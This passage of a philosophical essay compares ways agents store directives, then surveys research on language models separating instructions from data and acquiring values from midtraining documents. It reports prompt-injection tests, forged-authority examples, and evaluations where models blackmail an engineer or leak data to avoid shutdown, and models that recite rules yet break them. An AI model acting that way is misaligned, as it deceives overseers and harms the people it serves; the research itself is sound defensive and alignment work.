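Cn(*A*) stands for everything that follows from *A* in ordinary logic. We apply the definition from the inside out:

1. Work out everything that follows from the facts.
2. Find the pairs in *G* whose conditions are among the results, and collect their requirements.
3. Work out everything that follows from those requirements.

Chisholm's first three sentences become the pairs (always, go), (go, tell) and (don't go, don't tell). The input is that Jones doesn't go. The first and third pairs apply, so the output is that he goes and doesn't tell. The second pair doesn't apply, because "he goes" is a requirement and not a fact. The output conflicts with the input, which means only that Jones has violated a norm.

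A pair also differs from an "if" sentence in that we can't reason backwards through it. In Hansen's example, the Sheriff of Nottingham orders his men to hang everyone who lives in Nottingham Forest, and no member of Robin's band is hanged. By the ordinary rules for statements, it follows that no forest dweller shall be a member of the band, but as Hansen says, the Sheriff wasn't making rules about who could join. Input/output logic yields no conclusion about membership. But it never yields facts either, so Gibbard's porter can no longer reason from "Box 7 is not to be moved" to "Box 7 is empty". Step 3 also leaves Ross's paradox unresolved.

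Now suppose the foreman gives the porter a primary order and a fallback:

- (always, Box 7 is out of the store room tonight)
- (Box 7 is staying in the store room tonight, Box 7 is on the top shelf there)

On an ordinary day only the first pair applies, and the porter takes the box out. Then the lift breaks down, and the box is too heavy for the stairs. The input is now that Box 7 is staying, so both pairs apply. Together they require the box to be both out of the room and on a shelf in the room. That is impossible, and by step 3 everything follows from an impossibility.

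In a 2001 paper, Makinson and van der Torre dealt with this by setting aside just enough norms to make the output of the rest consistent with the facts. The primary order requires the box to be out, which contradicts the fact that it is staying, so they set that order aside. Only the fallback order remains, so the porter puts the box on the top shelf.

The primary order is still in *G*. If an engineer repairs the lift at five o'clock, the input changes and the porter has to take Box 7 out after all, without anyone repeating the order. A belief that "Box 7 will be out tonight" cannot easily reproduce this, since the porter would have had to abandon it when the lift broke. Beliefs about what the foreman ordered can reproduce it much more easily, because they were true all along.

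### Agents with separate beliefs, desires and intentions

Computer scientists had to decide how an artificial agent should drop its goals. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed an answer in 1990 that builds on Bratman's account of intention but defines intention from beliefs and goals. In their theory, an agent has a *persistent goal* that *p* if it meets three conditions:

- It believes that *p* is false now.
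- It has the goal that *p* will be true later.
- It won't drop this goal until it believes either that *p* has come about or that *p* never will.

Cohen and Levesque define intending an action as having a persistent goal to do it while believing, just beforehand, that one is about to do it. The belief requirement excludes doing it by accident. They also allowed a goal to depend on a reason, so a porter who clears the room because the foreman wants it clear can stop when he learns that the foreman has changed his mind.

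On this account, beliefs determine when an agent may abandon an intention, but the intention isn't a belief. Cohen and Levesque did not treat intention as a basic state, but they still needed goals.

In 1991 Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff treated beliefs, desires and intentions as three basic components, an approach that became the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. It lets an agent intend to carry Box 7 and believe that his back will ache afterwards without intending the ache, much as Broome's traveller intends to visit Venice but not to meet the handbag sellers. Srinivasan (2025), in *A Mīmāmsā Inspired Framework for Instruction Sequencing in AI Agents*, illustrates the architecture with a robot that has to deliver a package and intends to take hallway A to room 10. When it finds the hallway blocked, it gains a belief and revises its intention, but keeps the goal of delivering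 the package.

How easily an agent gives up an intention is a separate choice. Rao and Georgeff described a *blindly committed* agent, which keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. If someone has bricked up room 10, the blindly committed robot will keep looking for a way in. A *single-minded* agent also gives up when it believes success is no longer possible, and an *open-minded* agent also gives up when it no longer has the goal. Agents with the same beliefs could follow any of these three policies, and the logic of belief does not determine which one.

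Srinivasan's own logic, which draws on an Indian philosophical tradition of interpreting instructions, is meant for present-day AI agents. It offers proofs about putting instructions in order, which Srinivasan thinks language models still have no method for doing. An instruction with a stated purpose can be satisfied or violated, but it takes a third value if the agent doesn't intend to achieve the purpose. This third value looks like Vranas's "avoided", but it depends on the agent's attitude instead of the circumstances. Suppose a foreman says, "Clear the store room so that we pass the inspection." A porter who doesn't care about the inspection and leaves the boxes where they are hasn't violated the order on this account, though the foreman would say he had.

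### Conflicts in BOID

The BDI architecture has no separate component for what other people require. Jan Broersen, Mehdi Dastani, van der Torre and colleagues added one in 2001 with BOID, whose components are beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each contains "if … then" rules. The agent starts from what it observes and applies the rules in a fixed order of priority. It skips any rule whose conclusion contradicts what it has already accepted, so the order determines what kind of agent it is.

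Suppose it is six o'clock and Box 7 is still in the store room. The porter believes that he can't both move it and be home by seven. He has two rules that apply:

- Obligation: if a box is in the store room at six, move it.
- Desire: if it is six, be home by seven.

If obligations come before desires, the porter first accepts that he will move the box. Being home by seven would contradict that, so he skips the rule about getting home and arrives late. If desires come before obligations, he first accepts that he will be home by seven, so he skips the order and leaves the box. The designers called the first kind of agent social and the second selfish. The two porters have the same beliefs and rules and differ only in which type of rule they apply first, so an agent of this kind needs each rule to be labelled as an obligation or a desire.

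A fixed order makes the outcome easy to predict, but it ignores how much is at stake. The social porter ranks obligations above desires, so he will miss his daughter's wedding to move a box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection to ranking moral rules. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but the harm may be slight and the promise very important. It adds that one rule can conflict with itself, as when a mother can save either of her children but not both. Similarly, if the foreman wants Box 7 at the dock and Box 8 in the yard at the same moment, the porter needs a further ranking among his obligations.

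A rule that the porter skips stays in its component and may apply tomorrow. But BOID makes him ring his daughter only if he has a contrary-to-duty rule, such as "If you are going to be late, ring home." Such rules can reproduce what the agent does about Williams's remainder, but not the regret.

### One database of beliefs about commands

All these systems keep directives separate from beliefs. A rival proposal is to store only beliefs, some of which are about who commanded what. The porter's database might look like this:

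| Time | Entry | Source | Rank of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Ordered: leave no box in the store room | Foreman | 2 |
| 10:00 | Ordered: leave the store room as it is | Manager | 1 |
| 11:30 | Withdrew the 10:00 order | Manager | 1 |

Suppose the porter follows the highest-ranking order that he hasn't carried out and nobody has withdrawn. At 9:30 he should be clearing the room, at 10:30 he should leave it alone, and at noon he should be clearing it again. He never has to delete anything, because it is still true at noon that the manager gave an order at ten.

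The database also handles the other cases. The foreman's and the manager's orders conflict, but the entries recording them are consistent, just as a diary can list both of Foot's engagements. A fallback order is an entry with a condition, and if the porter violates the primary order, it is still true that the foreman gave it. The porter can even apply input/output logic to the entries, since it is true or false that a given set of orders requires something in given circumstances.

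A record of who ordered what also has an advantage over a bare list of things to do. Suppose the porter discovers that a prankster sent the ten o'clock message. He corrects the source, as he would correct any other false belief, and no longer has an order to follow. If he had written down only "Leave the store room as it is", he would have no record of the source to correct. Ordinary belief revision is therefore the right way to correct mistakes about what people ordered, while orders that people withdraw or carry out need only a new entry.

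But an auditor could copy the whole database and work out what the porter should be doing at noon as well as the porter can, without touching a box. The difference is that the porter has a procedure that looks up the winning order and carries it out. As with Lewis Carroll's tortoise, adding an entry that says "Porters are to carry out the winning order" wouldn't replace this procedure, because the auditor could copy that entry too.

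A Humean would describe the procedure as a desire to do as one is told, and a planning theorist might call it a general policy of obedience. Either way, it is a single standing state that isn't a belief. The proposal therefore doesn't reduce directives to beliefs, but it is a serious alternative to having a separate store for every directive.

The procedure must also distinguish the foreman's orders from his other statements, such as that there are twelve boxes upstairs. The table does this with the word "Ordered", so the database still marks its directives. Because the porter acts on whichever order has the highest-ranking source, he also needs a reliable way to fill in the source column. If he copies the source from the message, anyone can tell him what to do by pinning a note signed "The Manager" to Box 7.

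## Whether language models need a separate channel for instructions

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can follow instructions from the wrong source. The software around a model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents into one long text, and the model has to identify which instructions in it to follow.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives a harmless example. A developer tells a model that it is an email client, that it must never act on requests in emails, and that it should now summarise some. In one of the emails, a colleague called Daniel asks for a reply to confirm that his message arrived, and the model sends him one. Nobody was trying to trick it, and a human assistant would have just reported that Daniel wanted a reply. Ordinary computers avoid a similar confusion by marking regions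 of memory as "not executable", so that the machine won't run stored data as a program, but standard language models have no equivalent.

### Tokens and embeddings

Before a language model processes a text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up each token in a table to get a long list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings then pass through a series of layers, each of which revises a token's numbers based on the tokens before it. The model uses the final numbers to predict the next token.

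The table has one entry for each token, so "Move Box 7" starts out as the same numbers whether the foreman typed it as an order or it occurs in a letter he wants translated. As Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, the model gets information about what each token means and where it comes in the text, but not about its authority. It can't tell instructions from other text by their vocabulary either. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) compared developers' instructions with users' messages in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. Between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the instructions also occurred in the messages, depending on how the software split up the text.

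Developers add special tokens to mark where their message ends and the user's begins. Later layers can use these tokens, along with a passage's wording and position, to determine its role. But there are only a few of these tokens, and Wu and colleagues expect their influence to fade when the text is as long as a novel.

Here the question of whether an agent needs a separate channel for its directives arises in practice, but the labels mark which text has authority, not which text is in the command mood. Suppose the developer writes, "The code for the store room is 1234. Do not tell anyone the code." The first sentence gives information and the second gives a command. Hare's mark of commanding would distinguish them, but both get the developer's label. If a letter for translation contains "Close the door", that imperative gets the label for data. The labels also don't cover any values that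 a model picks up in training, for instance from documents about how it should behave. So the experiments mainly concern how an agent can tell whose directives to follow.

### The separation test

To measure the problem, Zverev and colleagues built a test called SEP, short for "Should it be Executed or Processed?" Each item has a task, some data and an unrelated request called a probe. They run the model once with the probe in the instructions and once with it in the data. A model that perfectly separates instructions from data answers the probe in the first run and treats it as more text to process in the second.

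In one item, the model must classify a statement about a disappointing product launch as positive, negative or neutral. The probe is "Tell me what a group of crows is called." The answer, "murder", is very unlikely to appear in a discussion of the launch, so its presence in the output shows that the model answered the probe.

Among the probes a model answers in the instruction part, the separation score is the share it doesn't answer in the data part. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are instructions, and leaves 60 of those 80 unanswered when they are data. Its separation score is 60/80, or 75%. Its utility score is 80%, a rough check that the model can still do what people ask.

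The full test has 9,160 items. The nine models in the 2024 study scored between 13.3% and 73.2% without special help, and the more capable models in a family tended to score lower. Zverev and colleagues suggest that this is because stronger models can do two tasks at once, which weaker models struggle to do.

These models are old now, but the researchers' attempts to improve them are still informative. A prompt explaining which part to obey raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, although GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it helped to write the test items. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, raised the average score from 37.5% to 95.5% across the seven other models that the researchers could retrain. But it also lowered their average utility from 67.8% to 50%, so they had partly learned to ignore requests in general.

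The low scores without help make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The researchers put the data in the user's message, and developers train chatbots to do what users ask. A model that mentions the crows may only be following that training. Acting on Daniel's email is a clearer failure, because the instructions had ruled it out.

### Rotating the embeddings of data

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives each token two possible embeddings. A token in the instructions keeps its usual embedding from the model's table. If the token is in the data, the software rotates that embedding by 90 degrees before the model processes it, which leaves its length unchanged. To do this, it takes the numbers in pairs and replaces each pair (*a*, *b*) with (−*b*, *a*), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotation marks every data token as data from the start, and it adds no numbers for the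 model to learn.

A model has to learn to use the rotation, so the researchers fine-tuned each model on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions, inputs and good responses, without adding examples that taught it to ignore stray instructions. They compared the rotation with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, using special tokens and a written explanation to mark off the data. They also tested the method of Wu and colleagues, which adds a vector, learned during training, to each token's embedding to mark the token's role.

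The six models tested had 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The table gives the separation scores for four of them.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Learned offset | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% |

Rotation raised all six models' scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. The largest gain, for Mistral 7B, is the least convincing because that model's utility score fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. But it did slightly better on another test of usefulness. The other models stayed about as useful as before.

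The rotation also helped on a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, web pages and tables. On average, models with ordinary fine-tuning obeyed 14.7% of the hidden instructions, and those with rotation obeyed 4.9%. Qwen 2.5 7B improved less, from 18.3% to 14.5%. Rotation made no difference on average in a test of whether models keep to simple rules when users press them to stop.

The learned offset did not consistently improve separation. Wu and colleagues had reported that it made models up to 18.68% better at resisting instructions they should ignore, but they used different training data, some of which included such instructions. The offset may have done less well here because its effect faded in later layers. With either method, a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish data from instructions at the first layer, but in later layers the offset lost most of its advantage over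 ordinary fine-tuning, while the rotation kept its advantage. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) proposes adding a role signal at every layer, which might prevent this fading.

Another experiment supports the view that the rotation itself makes the model less likely to follow stray requests. Zverev and colleagues took a model they had trained with rotation and removed the rotation only from the embeddings of a stray request's tokens. The model then followed such requests almost twice as often.

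The labels come from outside the model. Whoever sets up an email service can set its software to label all emails as data, and nothing in an email can change that label. This is much safer than trusting text because of the name signed to it. But it works only where the software can separate instructions from data in advance. A general chatbot often receives a request and a pasted document in a single user message, and the researchers left that case for later work.

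Even when text is correctly labelled as data, a model sometimes follows instructions in it. With rotation, Llama 3.1 8B had a separation score of 83.1%. Of the probes it answered when they were placed among the instructions, it also answered about one in six when they were placed in the data. There also seems to be no published test of rotation on a much larger model. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines the learned offset with special tokens and further training to handle five levels of authority, but it too uses a model with 8 billion parameters.

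### Telling roles apart by style

Ordinary models learn something about roles even without a rotation. In the ASIDE experiments, a classifier could distinguish instructions from data fairly reliably using these models' activations after several layers. But the models may rely on clues that usually, but not always, match the role.

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to carry out the task in the developer's message and treat the user's message as material for it. The model seemed to learn this, but its responses hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages. It was following the kinds of task that had been instructions during training, whichever message they appeared in. Training on swapped examples as well reduced this problem, but the model also gave special weight to whatever came nearest the beginning of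 the text, so it did much worse if general remarks came before the main instruction. The researchers got better results by leaving a gap in the position numbers between the developer's tokens and the user's. Like the rotation, this gives the model a signal on every token.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for internal representations of roles in models that already use role labels. They put different role labels around identical copies of web passages and trained a classifier, which they call a role probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the difference the label made.

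The researchers tested the probe on an ordinary conversation about gardening, which included the model's reasoning before it answered. With the correct labels, the probe estimated an average probability of 85% that this text was the model's own reasoning. The average was 83% when the researchers removed all the labels, and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's words. In this model, a passage's style mattered more than its label, and tests on other models gave similar results.

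Ye and colleagues conclude that models don't represent "has this label" and "sounds like this" separately. That may go too far, because a probe reads one pattern in the model's activations, and the model could represent the label more accurately in another. Even if it does, it may not use that representation when it responds.

A follow-up paper, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, October 2026), gives the probes mixed support. Gupta and Tembey adapted them to two larger models, with 35 and 26 billion parameters. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes' readings scored 0.707 and 0.770 at distinguishing texts that contained a stray instruction from texts that didn't. The scores were 0.822 and 0.802 for instructions the models had followed, and 0.631 and 0.757 for those they hadn't. So how a model represents a text's role has some connection with whether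 it obeys the text.

A different method, which measures how far a model's attention has moved from its original instructions, did better on the instructions the models followed, scoring 0.949 and 0.887. Gupta and Tembey, who work at a security company, say their study isn't a strict reproduction. They measured how much a text resembled a developer's message, whereas Ye and colleagues mostly looked at resemblance to the user's words or the model's own reasoning.

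### Whether training is enough

These results could mean that models need a mark on every token, or only that nobody had trained them well enough. The best evidence for the second reading comes from OpenAI, where Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (*IH-Challenge*, 2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow an "instruction hierarchy", an idea that Wallace, Xiao and colleagues proposed in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). Guo and colleagues rank system messages highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and text from outside tools.

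The rule for conflicts between roles resembles the way a BOID agent skips lower-priority rules. We start with every possible response and go through the roles from highest to lowest priority, keeping only the responses that each role's instructions allow. If a role's instructions would rule out all the remaining responses, we ignore them. During training, a second model kept writing new conflicting instructions, and a program checked whether GPT-5-Mini's response still followed the higher-ranking role's instructions.

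After the training, the share of conflicts that GPT-5-Mini handled correctly rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, averaged over 16 benchmarks. Against people who adapted their attempts to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. But the score for conflicts between system and developer stayed at 86%, and graders liked the model's ordinary answers slightly less. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) continues this line of research by making training examples from pairs of instructions for processing a text and using programs to work out the response to each.

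However, a model can score well without learning to distinguish roles. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples modelled on the 2024 proposal, then gave it a sentence lifting some of its restrictions. When the sentence was in the user's message, where it should have had no effect, the model refused 99.8% of the requests that the restrictions covered, compared with 100% before the fine-tuning. When it was in the developer's message, where it should have counted, the model refused 99.2%, up from 74%. The fine-tuning had made the model more likely to disregard this kind of sentence and worse at distinguishing the developer's messages from the user's. Guo and colleagues tried to prevent this by including harmless requests that look forbidden and counting refusals of them as failures.

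Pant and colleagues argue that training can never guarantee that a model will keep instructions and data apart, because training covers finitely many texts and people can phrase the same thing in endless ways. This seems right, but we rely on many things that come without a guarantee. Their argument about the later layers also assumes that instructions and data overlap there. Their supporting measurements compare developers' instructions with users' messages, which differ in subject and style as well as in source. They count ASIDE as the kind of mark to which their result doesn't apply, but models that use its rotation still follow some stray requests. Preventing documents from forging their labels ensures that the model receives the right label, but the model may not act on it.

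Training also doesn't remove the need for some mark. GPT-5-Mini had labels showing who wrote each message. If a letter contains the foreman's exact words, no amount of training will let a model tell from the words alone whether he is giving an order or someone is quoting him, so that information has to come from outside the text. It is still unclear whether labels at the boundaries are enough or every token needs a mark. To find out, someone would have to add the rotation to a large model trained like GPT-5-Mini and see whether it still helped.

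None of this supports the idea of a separate store for instructions. In ASIDE, instructions and data pass through the same layers, and the model can combine them freely. This is useful because a model asked to summarise Daniel's email can only report that he is requesting a reply if it understands the request.

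## Whether a model can acquire values by learning facts about itself

Role labels mark whose instructions a model should follow, but any tendency to follow those instructions has to come from training, as do the model's other values. Developers mostly train values using examples of the behavior they want. In 2026, several groups also trained models on text about how AI systems behave and why, which comes close to testing whether an agent can store its directives as beliefs.

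### Pretraining, documents and demonstrations

To build a chatbot, developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. The resulting base model can continue many kinds of text but has no settled character. Developers then fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are conversations where an assistant behaves as they want. They often add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

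Midtraining comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. The model learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, on thousands of synthetic documents that describe how an AI system behaves and its reasons for behaving that way. Other models write these documents to look like ordinary memos, reports or blog posts.

Teaching a model facts about itself is like giving a new porter a file about himself before his first shift. The file might say, "The porter keeps the store room clear because he doesn't want anyone to trip." Unlike an order, this sentence can be true or false. If reading enough such sentences made him care about people tripping, he would have acquired a value by learning facts. He would need something besides the facts if he could recite the whole file and still left boxes on the floor.

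If a model acquired values by learning facts about itself, that would not prove that values are beliefs. A belief might cause a new value without being one, as Smith allowed when he said that beliefs can lead a rational person to new desires. To show that the value consists in the belief, we would also need evidence that the value can't change while the belief stays the same.

### Cheese and affordability

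Demonstrations of behaviour are often consistent with several values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small base model on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences, such as for cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for American things.

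The two copies then generalised differently. The first preferred cheaper items in areas the conversations hadn't covered, such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents without the cheese training showed the same tendencies more weakly.

The documents seem to have worked like an explanation of the model's own behavior. Someone who believes he buys cream cheese because it is cheap will expect to buy cheap shoes too. But the test measured only the models' stated preferences, and stating them required no sacrifice.

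Li and colleagues also tested a harder case, in which a model acting as the email agent of a fictional company discovered that it might be replaced and could prevent this by doing harm, for instance by leaking company data. The documents explained why fear of being shut down can distort an agent's judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means. The demonstrations were short conversations with no tools or emails.

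With both documents and demonstrations, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Li and colleagues report that neither documents nor demonstrations alone came close to this. The lowest rates with demonstrations alone were 48% in the first model and 14% in the second, and those demonstrations included written reasoning. With many more demonstrations of this kind, the second model's rate fell close to zero with or without the documents. For that model, at least, the documents mainly reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

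The explanations in the documents also mattered. Li and colleagues started with five rules and either explained the reasons for them or added more detailed rules. Both changes reduced harmful actions. One common failure was reinterpreting the safety rules to justify harm. In the first model, explanations reduced this from 20% to 2%, while extra rules reduced it only to 12%.

### Claude's constitution

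Anthropic has written a "constitution" that describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In a test where a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the model had to generalise from them.

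The researchers framed the documents in different ways, including "Anthropic wants Claude to be like X", "Empirically, Claude tends to be like X" and "Claude has a preference to do X". None of these is a command. The first describes what the company wants, much as the inspector's report describes what the rule book requires. The second describes Claude's behaviour, and the third describes its attitudes.

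For each set of documents, Kutasov and colleagues also made a set of conversations containing the same information, in which a user asked about the assistant's values and it answered. With every framing, the documents taught the facts better than the conversations did, though only slightly better when the test used open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that models learn facts mainly from documents, and that conversations mainly teach them how to use what they know. Their conclusion does not cover which framing changes behaviour most.

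Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may memorise the constitution without internalising it, reciting the text perfectly but not acting on it. They found some evidence against this. Among their experimental models, those that remembered the constitution better also did better on open-ended questions and the blackmail test. But the amount and mixture of documents differed between models, so extra documents may have improved both memory and behaviour without one causing the other.

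They also found that the models answered "What does Claude think?" differently from "What do you think?" The difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. This is a little like Raz's meat-eater, who can say what a vegetarian should eat.

Demonstrations had a similar weakness. The researchers fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted temptations much like those in the tests. This reduced its average rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

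A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, worked just as well. Gibbard would expect this connection between judging and acting, since he thinks that judging what someone ought to do means requiring it of oneself in that person's position. A simpler explanation is that the model learned a way of reasoning about ethics and used it both when advising and when acting.

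### The Charter and the cheapest crew

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, set up an experiment that could test what a model knew separately from what it did. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews. Under a set of rules called the Charter, a crew must be skilled enough for the voyage, have any specialty it requires and have made fewer than three voyages that week. The job goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, and three further rules break ties. The Charter never mentions price. The rival policy maximises profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

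Their largest model had about 110 billion parameters. The researchers trained one copy on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the Charter, another on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a third on unrelated text. After some general conversation training, each copy learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the Charter's crew was also the cheapest. The researchers then tested the copies on assignments where the two policies led to different choices.

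Two further versions of the experiment replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with assignments where the policies disagreed and the clerk followed one of them. The table shows how often each copy chose the Charter's crew in the test.

| What the copy read about | All examples fit both policies | 164 examples favour the cheapest crew | 164 examples favour the Charter's crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks who follow the Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
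| Unrelated subjects | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Clerks who maximise profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

The first column is consistent with the cheese experiment. The examples were the same for all three copies, so the difference between 90% and 5% came from what the copies had read.

Later training can easily override the reading, as the second column shows. The copy that had read about the Charter went from following it 90% of the time to 13%. That was still eight percentage points more than the copy that had read unrelated text, whose rate also fell. Training in favour of the Charter overrode the reading less completely. After 164 such examples, the copy that had read about profit still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, slightly more often than it chose the Charter's.

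"Choose the cheapest crew" fitted all 8,192 examples, while the Charter fitted only 8,028. Only the remaining 2% of the examples gave any evidence about which policy to follow, and a model looking for the rule that best fitted its examples would choose by price. Surprisingly, the reading did little to counter this. When the researchers increased it to a billion tokens, the model followed the Charter 17% of the time instead of 13%.

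In conversation, the 164 examples made almost no difference. Baines and colleagues compared the two copies that had read about the Charter, one trained with the conflicting examples and one without. The copies did about equally well on a quiz about the rules and recited them about equally often when asked how they would choose a crew. They were also about equally likely to put rules before profit in everyday cases, such as choosing between a supplier favoured by a fairness policy and a cheaper one. So a developer who only talked to the model that chose by price would think it was committed to the Charter.

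Baines and colleagues also tested rules that the model had read about but never seen in its fine-tuning examples. This time every example followed the Charter, but two of its seven rules for choosing crews never decided the outcome. When one of those two rules decided the outcome in the test, the large model followed the Charter 53% of the time if it had read the documents and 19% if it hadn't. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, even without the documents.

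The documents helped less with these two rules when the researchers replaced the rules' worked examples with descriptions of the same length.

These results don't flatly contradict those of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning. Their later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Baines and colleagues trained another model by reinforcement learning on voyages where both policies gave the same answer. When the model didn't reason before answering, the documents made a difference of only eight percentage points. A version that reasoned before answering often used ideas from the Charter to narrow down the options, and sometimes quoted it, but still chose the cheapest crew.

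Baines and colleagues ran most versions of their experiment only once, and they think the leading AI companies may have better methods. The experiment is also much simpler than the situations that worry developers. But it shows that a model can keep describing and endorsing a set of rules after a small change in training stops it from following them.

### Whether the belief survived and the motive changed

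A Humean can naturally explain this by saying that the model still believes the Charter sets certain rules, but the 164 examples have given it a stronger desire to save money. On this view, the model resembles the depressed porter, who says that he ought to move the boxes but stays in his chair.

The model's response to prices seems to fit this explanation. Before the conflicting examples, price made little difference to its choices. Afterwards, it chose the Charter's crew less often as that crew became more expensive, as we would expect from an agent that cares about both rules and money. But a larger price gap is also easier to notice, and the researchers had to widen the gaps before models could reliably tell which crew was cheapest.

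If the Humean is right, the experiment also counts against treating the model's original attitude to the Charter as a besire, because it separated the attitude's supposed belief from its motive.

But the documents may have taught the model habits as well as beliefs. About half of the documents about the Charter contained worked examples of a clerk choosing a crew, and learning to predict a clerk's choices is practice at making them. Baines and colleagues tested this with a 12-billion-parameter model. It followed the Charter 22% of the time after training on unrelated text, 65% after training on the usual documents, and 37% after training on documents with no worked examples. Much of the original effect may therefore have come from imitation, and the 164 examples may have replaced one habit with another, with the model's beliefs having little influence on either.

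O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, found a similar difference when they used documents for another purpose, to keep a model fine-tuned on dangerous advice from becoming dangerous in general. They first trained it on documents about AI systems that give harmful answers only in a special mode, marked by an invented word. They then fine-tuned it on the dangerous advice with that word in the prompt, and tested it without the word.

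The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same later training but hadn't been trained on the documents. Documents that showed an AI system's answers in the special mode worked better than documents that only described the mode, although the descriptions also helped. This comparison somewhat favours the example answers, because the researchers had only about half as much descriptive text.

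Both studies suggest that descriptions have some effect but demonstrations have more. Even a description of how a clerk reasons gives the model something to imitate, because the model's behaviour consists of producing text. It is therefore hard to teach a language model a fact about behaviour with a document without also giving it some practice in that behaviour.

The model's beliefs about the Charter may also have been too weak to guide its choices. Recognising the right rule in a multiple-choice quiz is easier than applying seven rules to a list of crews. In the 27-billion-parameter model, neither a reminder to act as an AI clerk nor an instruction to follow the Charter by name made a clear difference, but the model followed the Charter more often when the prompt listed all the rules.

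This is hard to explain on the Humean reading. If the model had known how to apply the Charter and lacked only a motive, listing the rules shouldn't have helped more than telling it to follow them. The list worked because the model had some tendency to follow instructions but couldn't use the rules well from memory. A Humean might reply that a full list is just a more forceful instruction, but the list also supplies information.

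Another experiment by Baines and colleagues supports the idea that the knowledge was hard to use. They had models read about "Python 4", a fictional version of the Python programming language, and then trained them on programs that used four of its new rules but not four others. During this training, the models followed the other four rules less often. One of these was to write "and" in capital letters, and it is hard to see what desire could have made a model prefer lowercase, so models can fail to use what they have read without any change of motive. More reading did little to protect the Charter, though, so if the problem was weak belief, more documents of the same kind wouldn't fix it.

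What the model learned from its documents may also have been too imprecise to call a belief. After O'Brien and colleagues' training, a prompt that put the model in "sandbox mode" raised its rate of risky advice from 21% to 38%, although the documents had linked bad behaviour only to the invented word. Models they trained by reinforcement learning often still gave harmful answers when told they were *not* in the special mode. Someone who believed that he behaved badly only in a certain mode would take the word "not" into account. These models seem to have learned a looser association between words and behaviour.

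A model may also believe the documents without thinking they are about it. The gap between answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" suggests this, as does Kutasov and colleagues' finding that an earlier Claude model behaved worse in a test scenario when the AI system in it had a different name. The Charter documents described clerks in an invented world, so the model had even less reason to identify with them. But when Baines and colleagues reminded a model that it was such a clerk, or trained one on answers in which it spoke as a clerk, its choices hardly changed. This explanation seems to fit the Claude results better than the Charter results.

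The 164 examples may also have changed the model's belief about the job. A model could learn from them that *this* task calls for the cheapest crew, whatever the Charter requires and whatever the model would prefer elsewhere. It could then still recite the Charter and favour fairness in other cases without any conflict between its beliefs and its behaviour.

To separate these explanations, researchers could give the model a list of crews and ask which one the Charter selects, then ask it to assign the voyage. Baines and colleagues quizzed the model on the rules without giving it any crews to choose between. If the model named the right crew but assigned a different one, it would know how to apply the rules but lack either the motive to follow them or the belief that they governed this job. Researchers could find out which by asking it whether the Charter applied to the assignment. If the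 model couldn't name the right crew, its belief about the rules wasn't good enough to act on, and the experiment would show little about whether beliefs can motivate.
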